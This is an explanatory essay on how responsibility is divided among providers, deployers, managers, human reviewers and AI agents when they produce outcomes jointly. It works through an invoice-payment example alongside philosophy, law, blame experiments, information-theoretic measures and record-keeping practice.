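# Attributing responsibility for outcomes produced jointly by humans and AI agents

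## Joint production and why it hides who did what

Attributing responsibility means stating how far each party is responsible for an outcome, whether as a ranking, a share or a named cause. Courts do this after accidents, and employers do it when they set bonuses. Organisations now have to do it for work that people share with AI agents. These are software systems, mostly built on large language models, that take a general instruction and carry out many steps with little supervision. A joint outcome is a result that depends on what at least one person and at least one AI agent did. The result often looks the same regardless of which of them did well or badly. Most methods for attributing responsibility for joint outcomes come from economics, law and philosophy, and are older than AI. The practical question is whether the resulting attribution, often a number, helps anyone oversee the work.

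### The payments case

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to prepare its payments to suppliers. The agent reads each invoice and fills in the payee, the account and the amount. A human reviewer then approves the payment or corrects it. The firm that built the agent is the provider, and the company that put it to work is the deployer. The figures are as follows:

- The agent prepares 10,000 payments a month and makes an error in 2% of them, which is 200.
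- The reviewer finds and corrects half of these errors. The share that the reviewer finds is the catch rate, here 50%, and 100 wrong payments go out.
- The company has agreed standards for both parties: an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%.
- A manager has recently doubled the reviewer's caseload.

If *N* is the number of payments, *e* is the agent's error rate and *c* is the catch rate, the number of wrong payments is *W* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). Using either the actual or the agreed value for each rate gives four results.

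| | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent errs on 2% | 100 wrong payments | 40 wrong payments |
| Agent errs on 1% | 50 wrong payments | 20 wrong payments |

The formula assumes that the catch rate stays the same when the error rate changes. Real reviewers may look harder when errors are more frequent, for example if they encounter one in every 50 payments rather than one in every 100, but the simple version is enough to show the problem.

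### Five senses of responsibility

People who disagree about who is responsible for the 100 wrong payments may be answering different questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he held the winter storms responsible. Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane. The courts found him responsible for a crime and for the loss of life and property, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths.

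*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI systems. For joint outcomes, it helps to divide the list slightly differently, into causing the outcome, having a duty to answer for it, deserving blame, owing compensation and deserving credit. This version leaves out sanity because it is a precondition of blame, not a responsibility that anyone has for a particular payment.

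Causing an outcome is the least demanding of the five kinds of responsibility. Porter and colleagues require only that a party was a cause, even if there were other, bigger causes. On that test, the agent and the reviewer both caused each of the 100 wrong payments, and the manager may have caused some of them too. Even a storm can pass the test, so an AI agent can bear this kind of responsibility whatever view we take of its mind.

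The duty to answer is something one party owes another. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor owes a forum an explanation and a justification, and the forum can question, judge and perhaps impose consequences. In the payments case, the forum might be an auditor. Answering is different from taking the blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts the demand for reasons first, and lets blame follow only if the person can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The reviewer might tell the auditor that the caseload had doubled and that no one could check so many invoices properly. If the auditor accepts this, the reviewer has answered without incurring blame, and the auditor next questions the manager.

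Researchers disagree about whether an agent can have such a duty. Porter and colleagues say engineers can give an AI system tasks but not duties, because duties belong to legal persons and moral agents, and an AI system is neither. The payments agent can generate an explanation of why it chose an account number, but on Bovens's definition that hardly amounts to answering unless the agent can also face consequences. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think societies could arrange for agents to face consequences. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can assign separately, and they think a community can give an AI some of the duties without first deciding whether it is conscious.

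Porter and colleagues argue that a party deserves blame only if it caused the outcome voluntarily, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. In their view, AI systems do not act voluntarily because they cannot choose to act otherwise. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different reason: praise and blame presuppose an agent that can commit to an action and own it, whereas a language model draws each next word from a probability distribution. On this view, people can still judge the output wrong, much as they can call a thermometer faulty, but the responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

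The philosopher Frank Martela disagrees with Keshet about free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary killer drone, and concluded that both pursue goals, make genuine choices and control what they do. Martela argues that observers have to assume free will to understand and predict such agents, while Keshet argues that nothing the model produces means anything to the model itself. Better performance by agents would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Martela also says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so even this position does not go as far as blaming the payments agent.

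The law can require compensation from a party that did nothing blameworthy, such as an employer whose employee was negligent or a manufacturer whose product was defective. Whether an AI agent can owe money also depends on the law. US law does not currently recognise AI systems as legal persons, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) that have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Utah's statute (Utah Legislature, 2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, and applies the same ban to land, bodies of water and atmospheric gases.

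Legislators could arrange for an agent itself to owe compensation, whatever one thinks about its mind, and older law offers precedents. Leibo and colleagues point out that under maritime law a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell the ship if its owners don't appear. They also cite the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. The modern counterpart would be capital in escrow, or insurance, for each agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that legal personhood for agents would clearly require assets in the agent's own name that a court could take. In the payments case, the provider or the deployer would presumably still have to supply the money.

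Credit and blame are not always assigned in the same way. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) compares two professions. A scientist reviewing a paper may submit objections that a model wrote and that the scientist cannot defend, and is then formally answerable for a judgment that is not really the scientist's own. A journalist may check and stand behind a whole article and still lose standing with colleagues who learn that AI helped to draft it. In the payments case, if the reviewer introduces no errors into the correct payments, 9,900 a month go out correctly, 9,800 because the agent prepared them correctly and 100 because the reviewer fixed them. If credit means praise, then under Keshet's argument the agent can receive neither praise nor blame. If credit means only a good record, which the deployer consults when deciding whether to keep using the agent, then an agent can earn it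 on any view.

### Team production

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the problem of joint outcomes its classic form in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). Two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together. An observer who knows only the total weight they loaded cannot tell how much each man contributed. If each man carried his own boxes, the observer could count them.

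Alchian and Demsetz called this team production, meaning that the output is not a sum of separate outputs, one for each input. They also gave a mathematical test. Let the output *Z* depend on two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂. There is team production when the cross-derivative differs from zero:

∂²*Z* / ∂*X*₁∂*X*₂ ≠ 0

In words, the effect of adding a little more of one input depends on the amount of the other. Their example of production that fails this test is *Z* = *aX*₁² + *bX*₂². Each input adds its own term regardless of the other, so the first term is one party's contribution and the second is the other party's. Economists call such production separable.

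The number of wrong payments, *W*, passes the test because the effect of the agent's error rate on it depends on the reviewer's catch rate, *c*. That effect is *N*(1 − *c*), and its derivative with respect to *c* is −*N*, or −10,000. In the table above, lowering the agent's error rate from 2% to 1% prevents 50 wrong payments if the reviewer catches half the errors, but only 40 − 20 = 20 if the reviewer catches 80%.

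The same distinction appears in current work on delegating to AI. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) expect that human workers will come to manage and monitor teams of agents. In an experiment on splitting a budget among such agents, they calculate a project's quality by either adding or multiplying the quality of its tasks. They multiply when tasks depend on one another, as preparing and checking a payment do.

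An employer who can't measure how much each man contributed to the loading can still watch what each man does, which Alchian and Demsetz called metering the inputs. A supervisor can see how quickly a man goes back for the next item, how often he stops to smoke, and whether the load tips towards his side. These observations don't measure his contribution, but if effort generally raises output, paying and dismissing people on the evidence of their effort gives them a reason to work. It also costs less than estimating what each of them added. This arrangement doesn't settle who monitors the supervisor. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) recounts Bengt Holmström's 1982 proof that, when effort is hidden, no rule for sharing out exactly what a team produces will generally bring out efficient effort.

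For the payments reviewer, the inputs to meter would include the minutes spent on each payment and whether the reviewer opened the invoice before approving it. These signs are imperfect, since a person can open an invoice without reading it. Metering an agent is less straightforward. Hadfield and Koh observe that developers can try to design agents with no incentive to shirk, which would remove the usual reason for watching them. They also stress that agents are opaque and that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Someone who counts the agent's database look-ups may therefore learn that it was busy but little about whether it was doing the right work.

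Firms have a financial reason to monitor less. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a model by Demirer and colleagues in which a firm saves money by giving an AI several consecutive steps as one chain, because a person then has to verify only the last step. The intermediate steps go unchecked, but metering would require observing them.

### Contributions that nobody saw and contributions that do not exist

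Alchian and Demsetz's loading example involves two difficulties that people often confuse. Each party may have made a definite contribution that nobody observed. Alternatively, the inputs may interact so that no definite part of the total belongs to either party, in which case closer observation will not find one.

Contributions can be hidden even when production is separable and the human and the agent never interact. Suppose, in the payments case, that the agent prepares 5,000 payments and a clerk prepares the other 5,000, with no review, and the company mixes the two batches. Each wrong payment is then the work of exactly one of them, but if nobody marked the payments, nobody can tell how many of the wrong ones came from the clerk. That number exists, and one more column in the database would have preserved it.

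The original case has both difficulties. An auditor who sees only the 100 wrong payments can't work out both the agent's error rate, *e*, and the reviewer's catch rate, *c*, because the auditor has only one equation, *e*(1 − *c*) = 0.01. The agent might err on 2% of payments and the reviewer catch half the errors, or the agent might err on 1% and the reviewer catch none, or the agent might err on 10% and the reviewer catch 90%. If the company keeps the agent's drafts and the reviewer's corrections, it can count 100 corrections, add the 100 wrong payments that surface later, and calculate an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 50%. But if suppliers keep quiet about overpayments and only 50 of the wrong payments surface, the company will count 150 errors and overestimate the catch rate at 67%.

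Even with perfect records, the auditor could not divide the 100 wrong payments into those the agent caused and those the reviewer caused, because every one contains an error that the agent made and the reviewer missed.

Some claims about contribution remain definite. At the present rates, taking one percentage point off the error rate would prevent 50 wrong payments, and adding one point to the catch rate would prevent 2, if everything else stayed the same. Dividing the total between the parties also requires a rule for what conduct to compare each party with and how to share the harm that arises only because both fell short. Two careful auditors with the same records could choose different rules and report different shares without either making a mistake.

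Ye uses "contribution dissolution" for work whose final form does not show who shaped it. A person may write every sentence of a text whose central angle came from the system, or the system may write most of a text that follows the person's plan. A trace of the process can show where the angle came from, but Ye argues that it cannot determine whether that help was legitimate, whether it should reduce anyone's professional credit, or who is responsible if the judgment does harm, because those questions depend on the obligations and norms of the setting.

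The manager's decision raises both difficulties again. The company could find out whether doubling the caseload lowered the catch rate, and by how much, by looking at earlier months or by halving the caseload and measuring the rate again. Even if it learned that the reviewer used to catch 80%, the additional misses would depend on both the load the manager set and how the reviewer worked under it, so the company would still have to decide how to divide responsibility for them.

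## Deciding who can be held responsible, and who gets blamed

Before the company can divide responsibility for the additional misses, it has to decide who might share it. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the candidates included the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership and the regulators who had allowed the testing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*. In the payments case, they are the provider, the deployer, the manager, the reviewer, the agent and the user, a clerk who uploads the invoices. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point to people the company may never have met, such as data annotators and junior operators on short contracts. Their corrections help make a supposedly autonomous system reliable, and Medsker and Virmani argue that these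 workers can face liability even though hardly anyone sees their work.

### Control, knowledge and the capacity to answer

The company can ask three questions about each candidate:

- Control: could it have changed the outcome by acting differently, and did it have the authority to do so?
- Knowledge: did it know about the risk, or could it reasonably have found out?
- Capacity to answer: can it explain and justify what it did to someone entitled to ask, and face consequences?

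Philosophers have long treated control and knowledge as conditions of moral responsibility. A party that lacked knowledge may still be responsible if it avoided finding out. The capacity to answer follows from Bovens's definition of the duty to answer.

An operator can be given duties without having control over the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes the duties an organisation gives an operator from the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. The operator may lack the authority to carry out those duties. Even with full authority, the operator may be unable to correct the system because it is too opaque, or may have little effect on the result because of chance.

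| Party | Control | Knowledge | Capacity to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trains the agent and sets its defaults | Has its own test results, but may not know the caseload | Yes, as a company |
| Deployer | Decides whether to use the agent, and with what limits and checks | Can estimate both error rate and catch rate if it keeps records | Yes, as a company |
| Manager | Sets the caseload | Knows the caseload, and may know its effect | Yes |
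| User | Selects and scans the invoices | Can see that a scan is illegible | Yes, for the upload |
| Reviewer | Can stop any payment, in the time available | Knows that some drafts are wrong, but not which | Yes |
| AI agent | Fills in every field | Has the invoice data, though researchers dispute whether it knows anything | Can generate an explanation, but faces no consequences unless someone arranges them |

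The doubled caseload changes the reviewer's row most. If the reviewer works 160 hours a month and the caseload rose from 5,000 payments to 10,000, the average time for each payment fell from 115 seconds to 58. The reviewer can still stop any payment but has much less control over the catch rate. The reviewer can also decide how to spend the time, for example by checking the largest payments first, and whether to tell the manager that the load is too high.

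Suppose the catch rate fell from 80% to 50% as a result, and 60 more wrong payments went out each month. The manager controlled the caseload, so the manager's responsibility depends largely on what they knew. If the reviewer warned them, or if the monthly figures showed more errors getting through, the manager has to explain why they didn't reduce the caseload. If the reviewer said nothing and the company kept no figures, the manager may reasonably say that they couldn't have seen the effect. The deployer then has to explain why it ran a payment system without measuring whether the checks worked.

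### The responsibility gap

In the payments case, several parties have some control, some knowledge and the capacity to answer. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would sometimes leave no such party. His argument for this "responsibility gap", with the position of the machine itself spelled out, runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
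2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that its maker did not set and its operator cannot predict.
3. For some of the harm that such a machine does, then, neither its maker nor its operator is responsible.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for that harm.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap. In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He argued against blaming the programmers, because they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and because it makes choices they did not program. He also thought that an officer who cannot control which targets the weapon selects should not be blamed for its selection. He ruled out the machine because holding it responsible would require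 being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer. Since he held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

This argument is weaker in the payments case because the number of errors is predictable. Anyone with the records can predict that the agent will misread about 200 invoices next month and that about 100 wrong payments will go out, even though nobody can predict which invoices it will misread. A company that keeps using the agent anyway has accepted roughly that many wrong payments. The argument is more plausible for a new kind of failure, such as an update that passes all of the provider's tests and then causes the agent to merge two suppliers with similar names.

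Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander who decides whether to deploy an autonomous weapon has a kind of control over whether it does harm, even without choosing each target, and that being in command can be enough for moral responsibility. The company that deploys the payments agent is in a similar position because it can switch the agent off. A defender of a responsibility gap might reply that responsibility for a particular harm requires finer control than this, so the company is responsible for taking a risk but not for each thing that then goes wrong.

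Daniel Tigard (2021) also denies that there is a gap, but he does so by treating responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for explanations, criticising and imposing sanctions. One of these practices can make sense where another does not, and Tigard thinks some of them can extend to the technology itself. Porter and colleagues, who reserve duties for legal persons and moral agents, would presumably describe correcting or withdrawing an AI agent as maintenance.

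In 2022 Maximilian Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and proposed that people can close them by declaring themselves answerable for the harm, either in advance or afterwards. He rejected the stronger idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance. In 2025 he argued instead that the real difficulty is that many people are responsible for harm caused by AI, and it is hard to deal with them all in practice.

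The table above seems to show many responsible parties rather than a responsibility gap, but the practical problem remains because each party can blame the others. Medsker and Virmani write that no individual fully controls what an agent does, but also that its actions depend on permissions, training and a deployment that people chose. Both statements can be true if many people each have partial control. The two writers attribute part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use it for a being that can adopt moral principles on reflection. If a company attributes a failure to the agent's autonomy in the engineers' sense, it still hasn't explained who gave the agent access to, for example, a bank account.

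Institutions can settle some of this in advance by assigning duties to particular parties. Legislators do so through liability laws, and a company can do so by writing down who must monitor the catch rate. Such a rule makes somebody answerable, but a person given a duty without the means to carry it out may not deserve blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Many organisations respond to the fear of a responsibility gap by putting a person in the process. Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* discusses calls for such a "human in the loop" as a precaution. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that this person could become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's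 reputation. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, attention went to the operators' or pilots' mistakes, although the system's design had made it harder for them to understand what was happening.

The Uber crash partly fits this pattern. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver bore some of the blame. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of its safety drivers and its failure to prepare for the complacency that automation produces, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

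SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, who interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. All had regularly used an AI decision-support system for at least three months. In some jobs, the AI assisted a professional who made the final decision. In others, it had a managerial role, and workers had to justify departing from its schedule or allocation. The mismatch between control and responsibility was sharpest where the AI made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. These workers had no reliable way to register circumstances the system could not detect, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

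The interviewers chose contrasting cases, so their 16 interviews cannot show how common the problem is. They spoke only to workers, not to the managers or engineers. SmarterArticles also describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, which found that workers had to defend AI decisions they had not made.

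The payments reviewer has more formal power than the loan officer because the reviewer can change the result, but this may make the reviewer's position worse. The reviewer has 58 seconds for each payment, yet all 100 wrong payments show the reviewer's approval and not the manager's decision about the caseload.

### How people assign blame

Elish's examples do not show whether observers generally blame the human more. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested this in three studies in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; revised journal version 2020). Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story. Participants rated how much each party was to blame and how much it had caused the death. The researchers combined the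 ratings of the machine with those of the company that made it.

In some stories, the main driver was correctly steering clear of the pedestrian and the second driver swerved the wrong way. The second driver, the only one to make a mistake, got most of the blame. Average ratings did not differ significantly between human (53.4) and machine (49.8) second drivers.

In other scenarios, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Here the human got more blame than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study (786 participants) and at least 13 in the second (382 participants). Having a human in the car seems to have lowered the blame on the machine. When the machine was the main driver, its average blame rating was 57.2 with a human backup and 68.0 with a machine backup, although the two cars behaved identically. Participants rated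 humans and machines as equally competent, so beliefs about competence do not explain the difference. The difference disappeared in the third study (586 participants), in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

The payments case has the same structure as the stories in which both drivers were at fault, with the agent as the main driver and the reviewer as the backup. If the finding applies here, people will blame the reviewer more than the agent for an error the agent made first.

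*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in a setting closer to office work with an AI teammate. The 1,801 participants, recruited from an online panel, read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The first member was always human, and the second was either human or an AI system. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 (none to the first member) to 100 (all to the first member).

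| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | Paired with AI | Paired with a human | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in all | Another employee's | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4, observer | 601 in all | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
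| 4, participant | | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect sizes (*d*, the difference between the averages in standard deviations) range from small to fairly large. The human's share of responsibility was higher with an AI teammate in every comparison, including when participants judged themselves. In the first study, people paired with an AI still assigned slightly less than half of the responsibility to themselves, but they assigned less to the AI than people paired with a human assigned to their colleague.

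Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less autonomous than a human because it works within limits that others set. In their second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point average effect. However, participants rated autonomy after they assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit. Neither how much of a mind people saw in the teammate nor how threatened they felt by AI explained the effect.

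The researchers say that a 50–50 split would have been the rational answer because the story gave no reason to suspect either member. Whether it was depends on what participants took "responsible" to mean. Participants could think both members were equally likely to have caused the mistake, but reasonably move the slider towards the human because they believed only a human can deserve blame or answer for it. They also could not use the slider to assign responsibility to the bank or the company that built the AI. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and people's responses to imagined mistakes at a bank may not predict what they do after a real one.

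Some evidence points the other way. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that AI makes its users feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions. Awad and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed robots more than humans for the same decision. At companies that treat AI agents as employees, people checked the agents' work less carefully and attributed mistakes to the tool, according to research by Boston Consulting Group's BCG Henderson Institute, as reported by the software vendor Rework.

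Differences between the studies could explain this. Awad and colleagues found that when only one driver was at fault, people blamed that driver equally whether it was a human or a machine, but when both were at fault, they blamed the human more. An experiment in which a robot clearly errs alone therefore doesn't test joint failure. People's feelings of responsibility during the work may also differ from judgments of blame after it goes wrong. A reviewer might relax because the agent seems to be in charge and then get most of the blame when a payment goes missing, with each effect making the other worse.

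How a company presents its agent may also affect who gets blamed. If people blame humans because AI seems to lack autonomy, an agent with a name and a place on the organisation chart should attract more blame than a plain tool. That would fit the BCG research. Nyilasy and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a similar test in which the AI has broad delegated authority.

Who gets blamed also depends on which parties the researcher offers as options. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that studies disagree about whether the blame goes to the chief technology officer, the vendor, the board or someone else. A slider from human to AI cannot record any of these answers.

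### Measuring the human's share of a decision

If blame does not reliably follow control, a measure of how much the human influenced the result might correct it. Douer and Meyer built one from information theory. It uses entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain in advance has an entropy of zero. If *Z* is the output of the whole system and *Y* stands for everything that the automation observed, inferred and selected, the human's share is:

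Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the output that remains once *Y* is known. Douer and Meyer assume that this uncertainty can come only from the human. The share is 0 if the automation completely determined the output and 1 if the output was independent of the automation.

To apply this to the payments case, suppose that the company pays 1,024 suppliers equally often and that the agent's only error is to choose a wrong supplier's account at random. The output is the account that receives the money, and its entropy is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Someone who has seen the agent's draft can nearly always predict where the money will go, because the reviewer changes only 1% of drafts. About 0.18 bits of uncertainty remain: 0.08 about whether the reviewer will change the draft, and 0.10 about which account the reviewer will substitute. The reviewer's share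 is 0.18 / 10, or about 1.8%. A reviewer who caught the agreed 80% of errors would have a share of 2.8%, and a perfect reviewer would have only 3.4%.

These small numbers illustrate Douer and Meyer's main conclusion that the human's share is often low even when the human has major functions. They reached it by analysing a weapon system in which the human always makes the final decision. They consider policies that simply require a human in the loop misleading because such policies don't account for how much difference the human makes.

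However, the measure depends on which output is chosen. Suppose the company looks at whether the reviewer changes a draft, rather than where the money goes. If the agent gives no sign of which drafts are doubtful, seeing a draft does not help predict whether the reviewer will change it, so the reviewer's share is 100% for the same work. The measure also does not reflect the quality of the reviewer's work. A reviewer who ignored the drafts and chose accounts at random would have a share of 100% for either output.

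Douer and Meyer designed the measure for comparing systems in advance, and they assume a stable system with known characteristics. A doubled caseload breaks the stability assumption, so the company would need separate figures for the months before and after the increase. Within these limits, a low share could help protect a reviewer from the claim that human approval means human control, but it could not show whether the reviewer had been careless.

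In laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer also examined whether people's sense of their own responsibility follows the calculated share (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). Participants classified items with the help of automated systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants influenced the results and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a very good system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than they should have according to the model. Participants in Douer and Meyer's experiments did a task themselves, whereas those in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues imagined a scandal, which may be another reason the findings on blame look different.

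### One named owner for each agent

Companies are unlikely to calculate entropies to decide who is responsible. A simpler rule has become common in advice to managers: every agent should have a named human owner who answers for what it does. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* states the rule this way, and Rework recommends it instead of treating agents like colleagues.

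In September 2026, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe published a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, which SmarterArticles summarises. It asked experts whether responsible governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance will fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents this way might be fine when the stakes were low.

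This survey of expert opinion contains no evidence about which arrangements reduce errors. The experts did not vote on the named-owner rule, and someone could agree with the statement and still prefer shared responsibility. The rule comes from the four authors, who recommend naming a human accountable for every decision. They also recommend governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. According to SmarterArticles, these two recommendations are in tension because naming a person is much easier than creating a working system of shared responsibility.

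Naming an owner settles one of the three questions, because it guarantees that somebody has the capacity to answer, but it doesn't give that person control or knowledge. It also matters whether the company names an owner for each agent or for each decision. With 10,000 payments a month, only the reviewer deals with each decision, so naming an owner for each decision would probably put the reviewer's name on all of them. Naming an owner for each agent would let the company choose someone more senior.

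Responsibility is also harder to assign in longer workflows. A 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society*, which SmarterArticles describes as a conceptual framework, uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the gradual loss of moral responsibility over the steps of an agentic workflow. Suppose the company replaces its payments agent with three: one reads the invoice, one matches it to a supplier and one schedules the payment. Each has a named owner. When money goes to the wrong account, the owner of the scheduling agent can truthfully say that the agent paid the account it was given, and the owner of the matching agent can say that the invoice data was wrong. Nobody is responsible for the payment as a whole, so the company would need an owner for the entire workflow, including the handoffs between agents.

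The rule seems worth having if the owner can act on the answer. The payments agent's owner would need the power to suspend it, limit the size of the payments it prepares and change the reviewer's caseload, and would need to see the error rate and the catch rate every month. The head of payments might qualify. The reviewer does not, and neither does a manager who can change the caseload but has no authority over the agent. The head of payments cannot retrain the agent, so the provider would still have to answer for defects that the company could not have found.

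## Keeping records and finding the step that failed

The head of payments can explain a wrong payment only if the company recorded how it came about. By the time a supplier complains, the agent may be running on a newer model, and the reviewer will have approved thousands of other payments. The company therefore has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

### What to record

Suppose a payment goes to a supplier's old bank account. A log of outputs shows that the agent entered the old account number and the reviewer approved it. It doesn't show whether the agent misread the invoice or correctly copied a number from a supplier database that nobody had updated. An auditor needs to know what the agent saw to determine which happened.

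| | Agent | Reviewer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the party saw | Full instructions, invoice scan, supplier record | The approval screen, including any warnings | Monthly error and catch rates, messages from the reviewer |
| What the party could have done | Tools, permissions, payment limits | Authority to stop or correct a payment, time available | Authority over the caseload |
| What the party changed, and when | Every field entered and every database change | Every correction and approval | Every change to the caseload |

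In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much fuller records help in finding the step that failed. They collected 220 failed runs of AI agents and recorded the full input, output and raw tool logs for each step, along with each agent's configuration and the system's code. An AI investigator identified the step that failed in 17% of runs when it had only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it had all of this material.

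Technical logs usually omit managers' changes to caseloads, because managers tend to make them in meetings and e-mails. The company has to record those changes separately.

To rerun the agent from the same point, the company also needs the model version, the instructions, the sampling settings and the contents of the supplier database at the time. The provider may retire the old version, so the company may have to negotiate access to it in advance. Because a language model samples its output, one rerun proves little, but fifty can show how often the error recurs. If the agent misreads the invoice once in fifty attempts, the error looks like part of its ordinary error rate. If it misreads the invoice every time, the provider has a defect to fix.

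Nobody can rerun the reviewer in this way. The company can show the same draft to another reviewer, but that person will have different experience and will be tired at different times.

### Withholding the agent at random

The log of drafts shows what the agent produces alone, and the log of approved payments shows what the agent and the reviewer produce together. Neither shows what the reviewer would produce alone, because the reviewer always sees the draft first. To find out, the company can hide the agent's drafts for a random sample of payments and ask the reviewer to prepare those payments from the invoices.

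Suppose the company does this with 100 payments a month for five months, and 15 of the 500 go out wrong. That is 3%, compared with 1% when the agent helps, so the agent prevents about two wrong payments in every hundred. With a sample this small, the reviewer's true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 5%. Preparing a payment also takes longer than checking one. If preparing each payment takes four minutes, the experiment uses nearly seven hours of the reviewer's time each month. Unless the company reduces the rest of the reviewer's caseload, the experiment will lower the catch rate the company is trying to understand.

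The choice has to be random because a reviewer who picked the payments might keep the easiest ones, and the company would then be comparing different kinds of work. Randomisation can also reveal harm that doesn't show up in the logs. On handwritten invoices, for example, a reviewer might accept a wrong number from the agent's draft when they would have read the invoice correctly without help. The log would record an agent error and a missed correction, but not that the reviewer did worse because of the draft.

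The research group METR used this method in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The result is weak evidence about current tools because the trial used those of early 2025, but it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders their work. In February 2026, METR reported that 30% to 50% of the developers in its follow-up had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, a problem that other organisations should expect.

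### Legal duties and agent identifiers

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

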